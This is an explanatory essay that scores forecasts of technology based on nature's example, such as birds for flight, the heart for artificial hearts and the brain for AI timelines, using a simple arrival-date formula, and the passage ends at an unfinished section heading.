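# Forecasting technology from nature's example: the track record and its lessons for AI timelines

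## How a fact about nature becomes a date

Forecasting technology from nature's example means using something that an organism or organ already does to estimate when engineers will build a machine that does the same. Birds fly, hearts pump blood for decades, and brains think. Forecasters have based predictions about machines on each of these facts, sometimes naming a year and sometimes concluding that no machine would ever do the same. The method matters most today for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, because several well-known ones start from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does.

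### What an existence proof establishes

In technology forecasting, an existence proof is an example in nature showing that something is physically possible. A flying pigeon proves that something heavier than air can fly, but it doesn't show how much a flying machine would cost, whether its wings should flap, or when someone will build one.

A forecast based on a fact about nature needs an extra premise to supply the date. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives this argument for human-level AI: evolution produced human-level intelligence; if evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long; so, barring disasters or a decision not to, there will be AI before long. The words "before long" don't follow from any fact about evolution, and Chalmers openly stipulates that they mean "within centuries". He argues that humans should in principle be much faster than evolution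 because they have forethought and evolution didn't. That may be right, but "much faster than hundreds of millions of years" is equally consistent with AI arriving in the next decade and in the year 5000.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, questioned the same step. They pointed out that getting from "evolution did it" to "engineers soon will" requires some reason for optimism about engineers, and that reason has to come from outside biology. They also raised a problem peculiar to intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the intelligent beings there would still find that it had evolved on their planet, because otherwise they wouldn't be there to look. Human existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Flight doesn't have this problem, since people could easily exist on a planet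 without birds. Shulman and Bostrom thought the evolutionary record still rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been exceedingly hard to evolve, so the argument is still some evidence that human-level AI is feasible, though it doesn't indicate when.

### The formula

To get a year, a forecaster measures something in the organism and compares it with something that engineers have more of every year. In one line:

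arrival date = t0 + log(k × B / R0) / log(g) + L

- t0 is the starting year, usually the year of the forecast.
- B is the biological threshold: a quantity measured in the organism, such as power per kilogram or operations per second, which the forecaster takes as what a machine needs.
- k is the performance gap, the factor by which the engineered device does worse or better than its natural counterpart. If the machine needs ten times as much of the resource for the same job, k is 10. If it gets by on a tenth, k is 0.1.
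- R0 is the amount of the resource that engineers have in year t0, in the same units as B.
- g is the yearly growth factor of that resource. If it doubles every year, g is 2.
- L is the design lag, the time between having the required resource and having a machine that works.

The middle term is the number of years the resource takes to reach k × B. After n years of steady growth, the resource stands at R0 × g^n. Setting that equal to k × B and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms, which can be in any base as long as both use the same one. A forecaster who never mentions k or L has in effect set k to 1 and L to zero.

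In an invented example, the threshold B is 10^14 operations per second, the best computer manages R0 = 10^9, k is 1, L is zero, and computers double in speed every 18 months. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Speed grows by a factor g of about 1.59 per year, which is a fifth of an order of magnitude, so closing the gap takes five divided by a fifth, or 25 years.

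So each factor of ten in B or k moves the date by only about five years. Much of the method's appeal is that a forecaster can be wrong about the brain by a factor of ten and still get the decade right. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the same point about his own upper estimate of the brain's computing power, saying that another order of magnitude would "merely" add three to five years. But estimates of B can differ by much more than a factor of ten. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) is enough. At the example's growth rate, those four orders of magnitude shift the date by about 20 years, and disagreement about k could widen the range further.

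B may also measure the wrong thing. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a long dialogue attacking the method, points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities) will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy very differently. Yudkowsky claims that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know so little about how either one computes. This is a good objection to a bare comparison of quantities. It has less force where there is independent reason to think the chosen resource limits the machine, and a forecaster needs such a reason before putting any B into the formula.

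### What a wrong growth rate does

An error of a factor of ten in B moves the forecast date by five years, whether the gap is large or small. An error in g matters more when the target is further away, because it accumulates every year. In the example, the wait falls from 25 years to 17 if computers double every 12 months, but rises to 33 years if they double every 24 months and 50 if they double every 36.

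Forecasters have had trouble choosing a doubling time even for Moore's law, the well-known trend of regular improvement in computer chips. Bostrom noted that the law's doubling time had gone from one year to two and back to about one, and that people disagreed over whether the law concerned transistor density or chip speed. With his upper estimate of the brain's computing power, supercomputers would be fast enough in 2015 if the doubling time was 12 months, or in 2024 if it was 18 months. He doubted that the law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

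In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how such errors grow. They modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, a steady average rate of change plus random shocks. They tested the model on historical data for 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates. After rescaling, the forecast errors followed the same distribution across very different technologies and time horizons.

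A simplified version of such a model, with independent yearly shocks, shows where the error comes from. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past years, and the shocks have standard deviation s on a logarithmic scale, the variance of the forecast error T years ahead is s² × (T + T²/m). The T term comes from future shocks, and the T²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. With ten years of data and a 25-year horizon, the two terms are 25 and 62.5, so error in the drift adds more than twice as much variance as future shocks. If s is a tenth of an order of magnitude, the typical error after 25 years is nearly one order of magnitude, or about five years on the date in the example, even when the trend never breaks.

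Switching to another kind of trend rarely makes the forecast much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, in which cost falls with time, with Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from the two laws err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The formula also treats k as fixed, but it usually isn't. In Yudkowsky's account, arrival time depends on the available hardware, the available knowledge, and the hardware needed at a given level of knowledge. As knowledge grows, k falls. If it falls by a steady factor h each year, replacing log(g) with log(g × h) corrects the formula. AI forecasters do something like this when they count effective compute, which is the total arithmetic used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since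 some reference year. Yudkowsky doubts that this correction works, because researchers switch to methods that use computing power differently instead of running the old method with slightly less computation each year.

Even with the repair, someone has to estimate h. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the 2020 biological anchors report, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated from biological quantities how much training computation advanced AI would need, and a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Both assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. At the actual rate, effective compute grows by an order of magnitude in slightly less than a year, instead of 1.8 years. Correcting the growth figures in Davidson's model, while leaving the biological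 thresholds unchanged, moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

### The design lag

L is the term in the formula with the least supporting data. Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently fast supercomputer and AI researchers getting access to a comparable one, and he treated software as a separate problem. Chalmers thought hardware extrapolation was a poor guide because software was the main bottleneck.

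Some apparent lag may be a shortage of a resource that the forecaster forgot to count. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train. A forecaster who counted only the operations needed to run the classifier would have set the threshold a billion times too low, and might then have blamed slow engineers for the delay. Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell k and L apart. If a machine appears ten years after the resource passes B, the engineers may have needed ten years of design work, or the machine may have needed a hundred times as much of the resource as the organism does. At the growth rate in the example, both would produce the same date.

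### Four claims that people run together

"Machines will match the brain" can mean that they will do so some day, not before 2030, by 2060, or in about 2045. The formula has to provide something different for each of these claims.

| Claim | k × B | g | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible some day | Within reach of some machine | Not needed | Not needed |
| Not before a given year | The least that any design could get by on | Fastest plausible growth | Zero will do |
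| No later than a given year | An amount that is surely enough | Slowest plausible growth | The longest plausible lag |
| Around a given year | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |

"Not before" sets an earliest date. An organism supports this claim less well than any other, even though it looks like the cautious one. Carlsmith stressed that none of his methods gives the minimum computing power for the brain's tasks, since the most efficient way of doing them need not resemble the brain's. He observed that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it is strictly required. Evidence for a minimum has to come from somewhere else, such as a physical limit that applies to every design. "Never" is a "not before" claim with no end date, so the forecaster has to show that every possible design needs more than engineers will ever have.

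A latest-date bound ("no later than") fits the biology better, because the organism does the job with B. But engineers may not have the organism's design, so the bound depends on a ceiling for L. Karnofsky defended Cotra's report on roughly these lines in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that her model leaves out things that are almost certain to matter, including the difficulty of setting up training for some tasks and the chance of a breakthrough that makes the giant training runs unnecessary. He would still be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI (AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution) hadn't arrived by 2060, because computing power would be extremely plentiful by then and people would have had forty years to sort out the rest. Those forty years are an informal ceiling on L, with the design work done while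 computing power grows. However, he put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, which makes his latest date hard to distinguish from a median.

Yudkowsky didn't accept the estimate as even a soft ceiling, because that assumes the imagined design would work at all if scaled up, and he thought it probably wouldn't. His imaginary opponent in the dialogue replies that he then can't also call the estimate predictably too high. If the design works, the estimate is a ceiling, and if it doesn't, the true requirement might be higher. Yudkowsky concedes there is "some justice" in this and separates his claim that the biological estimate is very little help in predicting timing from his claim, based on his own view of AI, that the dates are too late. He is right to concede this, and the distinction matters when judging forecasts, because a forecaster can be right about the date for reasons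 that have nothing to do with the organism.

### Keeping score

Judging a forecast only by its final year discards too much information. In the invented example, if the true threshold were 10^15, ten times what the forecaster thought, and computers doubled every 15 months instead of every 18, the machine would still arrive on schedule after 25 years, even though two inputs were wrong.

The threshold, the resource trend and the capability each need a separate verdict of early, late or right, where "early" means that the forecast put the thing too soon. In the example, the forecaster was early on the threshold because he or she set it too low, and late on the trend because computers reached 10^14 sooner than forecast, after about 21 years. The forecaster was right on the capability, but by luck. A bound can fail in only one direction. A "not before" forecast fails if the machine arrives sooner,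 and a "no later than" forecast fails if the year passes without it. Separate verdicts also make it possible to score part of a forecast whose final date is still ahead, such as the growth rates in Cotra's report.

A forecast belongs in the track record if the forecaster reasoned from an organism or organ to a date, or to the conclusion that the technology was infeasible, and if anyone can now check the outcome. A passing mention of birds or brains isn't enough. The record includes mistaken claims of infeasibility as well as failed promises, because including only one kind would make the method look biased in one direction.

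Many dates rest only partly on biology. Carlsmith notes that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known forecasts of computers as powerful as a brain, both recognised that hardware alone would not be enough and added arguments about software. Anyone scoring such a forecast has to say how much of the date came from the comparison with the brain. Otherwise they will credit or blame that comparison for a guess about chips or programmers.

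## Flight: a threshold taken from birds

On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. For half a century before that, people had been using measurements of birds to infer what flying machines could do. Some concluded that human flight was coming and others that it was impossible, mostly from the same facts.

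### A test for flying machines

In *Flying* (Scientific American, 1853), a reader signing as "A Subscriber" asked naturalists to compare the weight of birds with their "volant strength", the part of their power that propels them through the air. Engineers could then calculate the same ratio for any proposed flying machine before building it. The writer claimed that a machine with less power for its weight than a bird "must inevitably fail", and hoped that knowing this would end many baseless projects.

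Here the biological threshold B is a bird's power per pound, and the performance gap k is 1. The Subscriber claimed that no machine would fly before it reached this threshold, but gave no date and didn't claim that a machine which reached it would fly.

The editor liked the idea but also wanted to compare the food that sustains a bird's power with whatever sustains a machine's. Power per pound determines whether a machine can stay up, and the energy in its fuel determines how long. Fuel hardly mattered for the Wrights' first flights, the longest of which lasted less than a minute, but it matters a great deal for any useful aircraft.

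In 1868 John Stringfellow exhibited a steam engine in London that seemed to pass the Subscriber's test. It weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced slightly more than one horsepower, going by the pressure on its piston. With the car and propellers it weighed 16 pounds, not counting water and fuel. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (1869) pointed out that a wild goose often weighs more than that and must use vastly less power. But the article then required machines to match another property of birds. It concluded that people wouldn't fly until somebody discovered a new material, because no available one was as strong, rigid and elastic for its weight as a goose quill.

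### LeConte's argument that flight was impossible

The geologist Joseph LeConte went further and argued in 1888 that flight would never come. A newspaper reprinted the core of his case from Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. An animal's strength grows with the square of its size, but its weight grows with the cube. If it doubles in every dimension, it becomes four times as strong and eight times as heavy.
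2. So above some weight no animal can fly. Natural selection has had ages to perfect birds, and the limit it has reached is not much above 50 pounds.
3. A bird is a far more effective machine than any that people can hope to make, so a flying machine can't weigh more than 50 pounds either.
4. A flying machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. A bird's brain weighs perhaps an ounce, whereas the engineer weighs 150 pounds.
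5. Therefore a machine that raises, sustains and propels itself is impossible.

LeConte was right that the machine would be heavy. The Wright Flyer weighed up to 745 pounds at launch, according to Simanaitis Says (2018), about 15 times his 50-pound limit. That limit is roughly right for living birds, though some extinct pterosaurs were probably much heavier. But LeConte was wrong that birds are better machines, and he needed that claim to apply a limit on animals to engines.

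LeConte's conclusion depended so heavily on that claim that, in a simplified calculation, even a modest advantage for engines over muscle would have overturned it. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed. If a flyer grows but keeps its shape, its weight increases faster than its wing area, so its speed must rise with the square root of its length. Drag per pound stays about the same, so the power needed per pound also rises with the square root of length, or equivalently the sixth root of weight. Going from 50 pounds to 745 therefore requires only about 57% more power per pound. A motor with twice the power per pound of muscle would raise the weight limit 64-fold, from 50 pounds to 3,200. The calculation ignores the strength of the frame, which LeConte was right to worry about, but engineers don't have to use a bird's shape or bones.

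LeConte revised his argument in 1894, after the astronomer Samuel Langley had experimented with flat plates moving through the air. The engineer Octave Chanute described those experiments that year in the *Conclusion* (Chanute, 1894) to his survey *Progress in Flying Machines*. Langley had supported as much as 209 pounds per horsepower with a plate tilted at two degrees. That figure left out the air resistance of a frame and car, but complete fixed-wing models had supported 72 to 110 pounds per horsepower in level flight. Chanute estimated 77 pounds per horsepower for a flying pigeon, though he admitted this was partly conjecture. So a rigid wing could hold up about as much weight per horsepower as a bird does, without flapping.

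Chanute then worked out how heavy a motor each type of machine could carry. He thought that flapping wings and fixed wings would both support about 100 pounds per horsepower. But flapping constantly reverses the strain on the frame, so the frame has to be heavier, leaving only a quarter of the total weight for the motor and fuel, compared with half in a fixed-wing machine. That allows 25 pounds per horsepower with flapping wings and 50 with fixed ones. Lifting screws, as in a helicopter, would allow only 15. He put bird muscle in ordinary flight at 20 pounds per horsepower. If his estimates were right, a fixed-wing machine could fly with a motor two and a half times as heavy for its power as a bird's muscles. That makes k about 0.4 for fixed wings, and it would have been different for the other types.

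### Opposite forecasts from the same birds

Three years before LeConte's article, T. W. Mather's *Flying-Machines* (1885) drew the opposite conclusion in the same magazine. Mather agreed that a bird has great power for its weight, but thought engineers could exceed it. He also doubted that birds use their power in the best way, and compared copying a wing to building a steam road-wagon by imitating a horse. He took birds as an existence proof that flying machines were possible. He was certain that someone would eventually solve the problem, but he didn't say when.

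Mather was much too pessimistic about the power required. He imagined a 600-pound machine with 246 square feet of wing, the same area per pound as an Australian crane. He reasoned that to lift itself, the machine would have to drive a column of air of that area downwards at 22 miles an hour, which would take at least 18 horsepower. Scaled by weight, the Flyer would have needed about 22 horsepower, but it flew with about 12.

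The difference comes from how a wing works. The upward force depends on the mass of air pushed down each second times the speed it gains, while the power depends on that mass times the square of the speed. Pushing a lot of air gently therefore takes less power than pushing a little air hard to produce the same lift, and a wing moving forwards can push a lot of air because it keeps meeting fresh air. Mather partly saw this, calculating that once his machine was up and facing a 23-mile-an-hour wind, it could hold its place with seven and a half horsepower.

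The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the same square-cube argument as LeConte in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), and concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. He wrote that the largest flying animal is the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal. He predicted that the first successful machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying even one person would require discovering a new metal or a new force.

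In another article, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates to 22 October 1903, Newcomb asked how the pilot of an aeroplane would stop, since only its speed holds it up. The Wrights flew eight weeks later. A New York Times editorial from the same month as Newcomb's article made an even gloomier forecast, based on the time that evolution took to produce birds. In the version of his article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb considered it as thoroughly demonstrated as any physical fact could be that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he was still doubtful in September 1908. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quoted his words against him after a young man had flown from St. Louis to New York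 by way of Chicago in a machine of metal, wood and canvas.

Newcomb did restrict his law to machines of the same design, and he conceded Alexander Graham Bell's point that an inventor could get round it by using many small machines instead of one large one. But he didn't see how anyone would combine the small machines' forces, so he treated the restriction as though it made no practical difference.

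Chanute accepted the law too, and sensibly concluded that experimenters should build the smallest machine that could carry one man. He predicted that people would fly, "perhaps at no very distant day", in a machine with fixed, curved wings, once somebody solved the problem of balance. This is the best of the forecasts, although "no very distant day" is hard to score. But when he used the law to set his own limit, he did no better than the sceptics. He thought that flying machines would seldom carry more than ten passengers.

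### Did engines match birds in 1903?

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) treats flight as a success for the method. Kokotajlo imagines a forecaster of the late 1800s, Shorty, who says that flying machines should become possible once motors have more power for their weight than bird muscle, and that working out the details should take only a few years. An opponent replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Shorty's modern counterpart makes the same argument about AI, with the computation a human brain does in a lifetime as the threshold.

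Kokotajlo had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect power and weight figures for historical engines, and plotted their power-to-weight ratios against that of one bird species' muscles. Engines improved over time and reached the bird's level at about the date of the first flight, which he took to show that Shorty was "entirely correct". He thought the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but engine power determined the decade in which it was invented. He acknowledged that the search found no power or weight figures for many engines and that most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, but he didn't think either flaw would change the result much.

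One horsepower per pound is about 1,644 watts per kilogram, so readers can redo the comparison by dividing 1,644 by an engine's pounds per horsepower to get its watts per kilogram. Museums Victoria lists the 1903 Wright engine at 140 pounds with the flywheel, producing 8.25 horsepower at 670 revolutions per minute or slightly more than 11 at 1,000. Wright State University Libraries put its maximum at over 12 horsepower. *1904-05 Wright Engines* describes the brothers' third engine, which weighed 180 pounds and produced 18 to 25 horsepower.

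Modern measurements of muscle power supplement Chanute's estimates. *Birds repurpose the role of drag and lift to take off and land* reports that the flight muscles of parrotlets averaged 211 watts per kilogram on short flights between perches. *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output* gives the highest figure measured over a full cycle of contraction as about 400 watts per kilogram, in quail taking off explosively to escape.

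| Muscle or engine | Watts per kilogram | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bird muscle, ordinary flight | 82 | Chanute |
| Parrotlet muscle, short flights | 211 ± 69 | *Birds repurpose the role of drag and lift* |
| Bird muscle, rising | 274–329 | Chanute |
| Quail muscle, escape take-off | about 400 | *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output* |
| Stringfellow's steam engine and boiler, 1868 | 138 | Scientific American |
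| Hiram Maxim's steam engine, by 1894 | 205 | Chanute |
| Wright engine, 1903, at 670 rpm | 97 | Museums Victoria |
| Wright engine, 1903, at 1,000 rpm | 129 | Museums Victoria |
| Wright engine no. 3, 1904–05 | 164–228 | *1904-05 Wright Engines* |

At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the 1903 engine had about 1.6 times as much power per kilogram as Chanute's bird in ordinary flight, but three-fifths as much as the parrotlets and a third as much as the quail. So Kokotajlo's claim holds to within a factor of about three, which is pretty good for a comparison between a petrol engine and birds.

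The date holds up less well, because it depends on which figure for bird power is used. Stringfellow's engine matched the figure for ordinary flight in 1868, so the design lag L was 35 years. Maxim's steam engine nearly matched the parrotlets by 1894, which makes the lag about nine years. The Wrights flew before their engine came anywhere near matching the quail, so by that measure the lag is negative. Kokotajlo argued that his graph would look basically the same if bird muscle were twice or half as powerful. But the figures in the table differ by a factor of five, and anyone forecasting the year would have needed to know which one to use.

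Ordinary flight is probably the fairest comparison, since an aeroplane that runs along a track doesn't need the burst of power that a bird uses to spring into the air. It also gives the longest lag, which weakens Shorty's case. Stringfellow's figure may be too favourable, because it was calculated for a very small engine, and an engine big enough to lift a person might not have done as well. If we leave it out, light experimental steam engines passed the threshold by the early 1890s, and the lag was roughly a decade.

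The Flyer also passes the Subscriber's test, which used the weight of the whole bird and not only its muscle. The Flyer weighed 745 pounds and had 12 horsepower, or 62 pounds per horsepower. The figure for Chanute's pigeon was 77, so the Flyer had slightly more power for its weight. But Chanute thought that bird muscle works three or four times as hard when rising as in ordinary flight. If the Subscriber had measured pigeons at take-off, the Flyer would have failed the test by a factor of about three.

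### Was power the key variable?

Hindsight may have influenced Kokotajlo's choice of power-to-weight, since he made it in 2021, although he guessed that this was the right variable before he had the data. The Subscriber's letter is a better defence of the choice, because it singled out the same ratio fifty years before the Flyer. But other careful observers of birds singled out the strength of a quill, or the weight of the largest species. Nobody in 1890 could have known that the Subscriber had chosen best, and the other choices led to forecasts of "not until we have new materials" and "never".

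People working on flight in the 1890s thought that balance had replaced power as the main obstacle. Nine years before the Flyer, Chanute wrote that the motor had justly been considered the hardest problem, but that steam engines were now light enough to make a start. Almost every practical experiment that he reviewed had failed for lack of balance, and he listed steering, taking off and landing safely as further problems. He had already argued in *Aeroplanes* (Chanute, 1893) that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal was attacking perhaps the most important problem of all by trying to keep his balance in the air.

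The Wrights got their engine quickly, which also suggests that power wasn't what had held up flight for decades. They wanted 8 to 10 horsepower from less than 200 pounds and, according to NASA, couldn't buy an engine that met this goal. At 8 horsepower and 200 pounds, that is only 66 watts per kilogram, which is below every figure for bird muscle in the table. The Wrights, who ran a bicycle shop, and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, designed and built their own engine in a matter of months.

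Kokotajlo could reply that the Wrights built their engine quickly only because car makers had already done the hard part. *1903 Engine*, a history of the motor, explains that the Wrights cast their engine block from an aluminium alloy, and that Benz and Daimler were already making engines with aluminium blocks. This is a fair point, and it means the engine trend did matter. But it doesn't show that engines alone determined the decade in which flight arrived, because wings and control were improving over the same years. A graph of only one of the three can't show which was delaying flight.

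Kokotajlo also argued that more power makes the rest of the problem easier. With engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, even a crude and inefficient design would fly, so somebody would have built a flying machine without the Wrights' insights. His example was a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. He later admitted that the example was wrong, because a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft. His general point still holds, since spare power does make up for heavy frames and poor wings, but it helps less with balance, the problem Chanute cared about most.

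So matching birds' power-to-weight ratio was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, but in 1979 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel. It had very long wings and weighed less than its pilot. The Subscriber's "must inevitably fail" was wrong in principle, although with the materials of 1903, a machine with much less power for its weight than a bird would have been very unlikely to carry anyone.

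### Fusion as a counterexample

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay asked whether other technologies would support the opposite lesson, and one suggested nuclear fusion. Stars are the only natural examples of sustained fusion. A Shorty of fusion research could have said that the key variables are temperature and pressure, and that a working reactor would follow soon after engineers matched the Sun on both. Kokotajlo at first accepted that they had done so some time ago and that the hard part was controlling the plasma. Commercial fusion power still hasn't arrived. In the comments on *racing towards fusion and ai*, Jeffrey Heninger discussed the comparison with AI and still treated an experiment with reactor-like conditions as a future event to predict.

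Another reader replied that the Sun is the wrong target. It produces very little power for its size and shines brightly only because it is enormous, so even a perfectly controlled ounce of it would be useless as a power station. A reactor has to produce far more power for its size than the Sun does, and on this view fusion is delayed mostly because reactors haven't reached that threshold yet. Kokotajlo agreed and stopped counting fusion as a case against Shorty.

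He gave it up too easily. The reply successfully defends the idea that progress depends mainly on a few measurable quantities, but not a forecast based on nature's example, because that example supplied the wrong value of B. Someone who used the Sun to set a date would have predicted fusion decades too early. A flying machine happened to need about as much power for its weight as a bird, but for fusion k was much larger than 1, and only knowledge of reactors could have shown that.

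Kokotajlo called the case of flight weak evidence that AI will arrive soon after computers reach the brain-based threshold, though his graph might be read as a stronger claim. He wanted a more thorough study of attempts to build things with an obvious biological counterpart, and thought that if flight turned out to be typical of them, that would be strong evidence for short timelines.

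## Artificial hearts, molecular machines and self-fertilising crops

The Wrights flew within a decade or so of engines matching bird muscle, but artificial hearts have taken longer. By 1969 a machine could pump enough blood to keep a person alive, yet in March 2026 no device on the market was approved as a permanent replacement for the human heart. The main obstacle was never pumping power or any other single quantity that a forecaster could have plotted.

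### A heart by Valentine's Day

In 1963 prominent researchers told the US Congress that an artificial heart was possible with more money. The next year the National Heart Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), started a programme with $581,000 to develop a mechanical heart that would fit entirely inside the body. According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart*, the Heart Institute's advisory council thought the problems were "largely engineering in nature" and so supported running the programme like the space programme.

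The National Library of Medicine's *Directing the Artificial Heart Program at NIH, 1972-1974* describes a master plan in which private firms would compete to develop components and materials by the end of 1967, the winner would build prototypes by the autumn of 1969, and specifications for mass production would be ready by 1970. Caplan and Zink's *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices* (1995, later revised) gives a more precise goal of testing a total artificial heart in a person by 14 February 1970. A total artificial heart replaces both ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers.

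Surgeons outside the government made similar forecasts. The Houston surgeon Michael DeBakey, who had pressed for the programme, told a reporter for Time's *Surgery* in the mid-1960s that a heart could be ready for permanent implantation within three to five years if $50 million were available immediately. He said materials were the obstacle, because the existing ones damaged blood and might stiffen with use. But he also asked whether it was presumptuous to say artificial hearts that had worked for 40 hours could work for 40 years, which is almost 9,000 times as long.

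Adrian Kantrowitz, a surgeon in New York, was more pessimistic. In The Press' *Artificial Heart* (1966), he estimated that an artificial heart for humans would take 30 years at the current rate of progress, or five if the country spent as much on it as on the moon landing. He pointed out that no power source was close to suitable for permanent implantation, partly because a motor inside the body would build up heat.

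James Shannon, the director of NIH, disagreed with his own institute's programme. He wrote to his superiors in 1966 that totally replacing the heart wasn't currently feasible, and that concentrating money on it would hold back other ways of reducing deaths from heart disease. He didn't say when it would become feasible. He then moved some of the programme's money into other heart research, and the programme's supporters could later blame part of the delay on that decision.

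### How much of the date came from biology

The natural heart contributed very little to these dates. It showed that a pump small enough to fit in the chest can run for a lifetime, and it gave engineers a specification. According to an October 1965 report reprinted in Science News' *Artificial heart readied*, the finished device was expected to closely resemble a real heart in weight, size and shape. But nobody measured a quantity in the heart and worked out when engineers would reach it. In the formula's terms, the whole wait was design lag (L), which forecasters had to estimate from something other than the heart.

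They got it mostly from the Apollo programme. The government had promised to land a man on the moon before the end of the 1960s, and the target date for the heart was six weeks after that deadline. Kantrowitz explicitly made his shorter forecast depend on spending on the scale of the moon programme. Caplan and Zink also mention two medical precedents. The heart-lung machine could replace the heart's pumping for a few hours during surgery, and the kidney dialysis machine had made doctors more confident that machines could replace organs.

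So the missed dates are mainly evidence against forecasting medicine by analogy with Apollo. Clarence Dennis, a surgeon who took over the programme in 1972, thought the analogy failed because the artificial heart programme had started without enough knowledge of physiology, blood or synthetic polymers. In his view, systems engineering works well when people already have the basic science. The programme's contractors were designing implants with little thought for their size and weight or how they would get rid of heat.

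The biological example is partly to blame, though. Anyone who sees the heart as a pump will naturally conclude that the task is to build a pump, which engineers already knew how to do.

### Sixty-four hours

On 4 April 1969, DeBakey's former colleague Denton Cooley put an artificial heart into Haskell Karp, whose own heart couldn't restart after surgery. A large bedside console sent bursts of compressed air through hoses in the chest wall, inflating and deflating balloons inside two pumps (Bagley, 2026, *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*). The longest-surviving animal with an early version in DeBakey's laboratory had lived only about 24 hours.

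Karp's circulation was excellent at first, but the device tore apart red blood cells so quickly that his kidneys failed. After 64 hours, Cooley replaced the device with a donor heart, and Karp died 32 hours later.

Taken literally, the programme's goal was to test a total artificial heart in a person before 14 February 1970, and this met it ten months early. It also came within the five years the 1965 report had allowed for a heart pumping in a human chest. But the programme wanted a heart that fitted inside the body. Cooley's needed a bedside console, and he meant it only to keep Karp alive until a transplant. Caplan and Zink count the goal as missed, and so does Science News, which dates the first artificial heart to 1982. They are right about what the programme was trying to achieve, but a forecast that specifies only a "test" leaves plenty of room to dispute whether it came true.

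Later in 1969, a task force sponsored by the institute concluded that the most serious technical problem was finding materials entirely compatible with human blood. It added that wires or hoses through the skin could let in lethal infections, and that a fully implantable power source was years away. Artificial hearts ran into all of these problems over the next half-century.

### Why pumping was the easy part

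*Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* (Fuchs and Kadio, 2026) explains how mechanical blood pumps cause both clotting and bleeding. Blood normally touches only the living lining of the blood vessels. Artificial surfaces and mechanical valves encourage clots, which can travel to the brain and cause a stroke, so patients need anti-clotting drugs. Pumps also make patients bleed because they subject blood to high shear stress, the force exerted when neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. The stress at the wall of a large artery is normally 14 to 36 dynes per square centimetre, while the older air-driven total artificial hearts produce peaks of 100 to 500.

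High shear unfolds von Willebrand factor, a long protein that helps blood to clot, and exposes a site where an enzyme cuts it. Once the longest molecules are gone, patients bleed more easily in the gut and brain. Doctors can't fix this by adjusting the dose of anti-clotting drugs, because a higher dose worsens the bleeding and a lower one allows clots to form.

Artificial hearts are hard to power without risking infection. A hose or cable through the skin gives bacteria a permanent way in, and they grow in films that antibiotics can't easily clear. Removing it prevents this, but the power source then has to fit inside the body or send energy across intact skin. A natural heart needs no separate power source because it takes its fuel and oxygen from blood, which also carries away its heat.

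Wear is also a problem, because a plastic membrane, unlike heart muscle, can't maintain itself while it works. Bagley calculates that a heart beating 100 times a minute completes more than 50 million cycles a year. At that rate, DeBakey's 40 years would mean more than two billion cycles, compared with 240,000 in 40 hours.

Even a pump that solved all of this would lack some of the heart's other functions. The heart releases the hormone atrial natriuretic peptide when its upper chambers stretch, and it responds to nerves and to hormones in the blood. Fuchs and Kadio argue that engineers have yet to reproduce these functions. Lacking them probably matters less to a patient in the first year than clots and infections do, but it would matter in a device meant to last decades.

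### The plutonium heart

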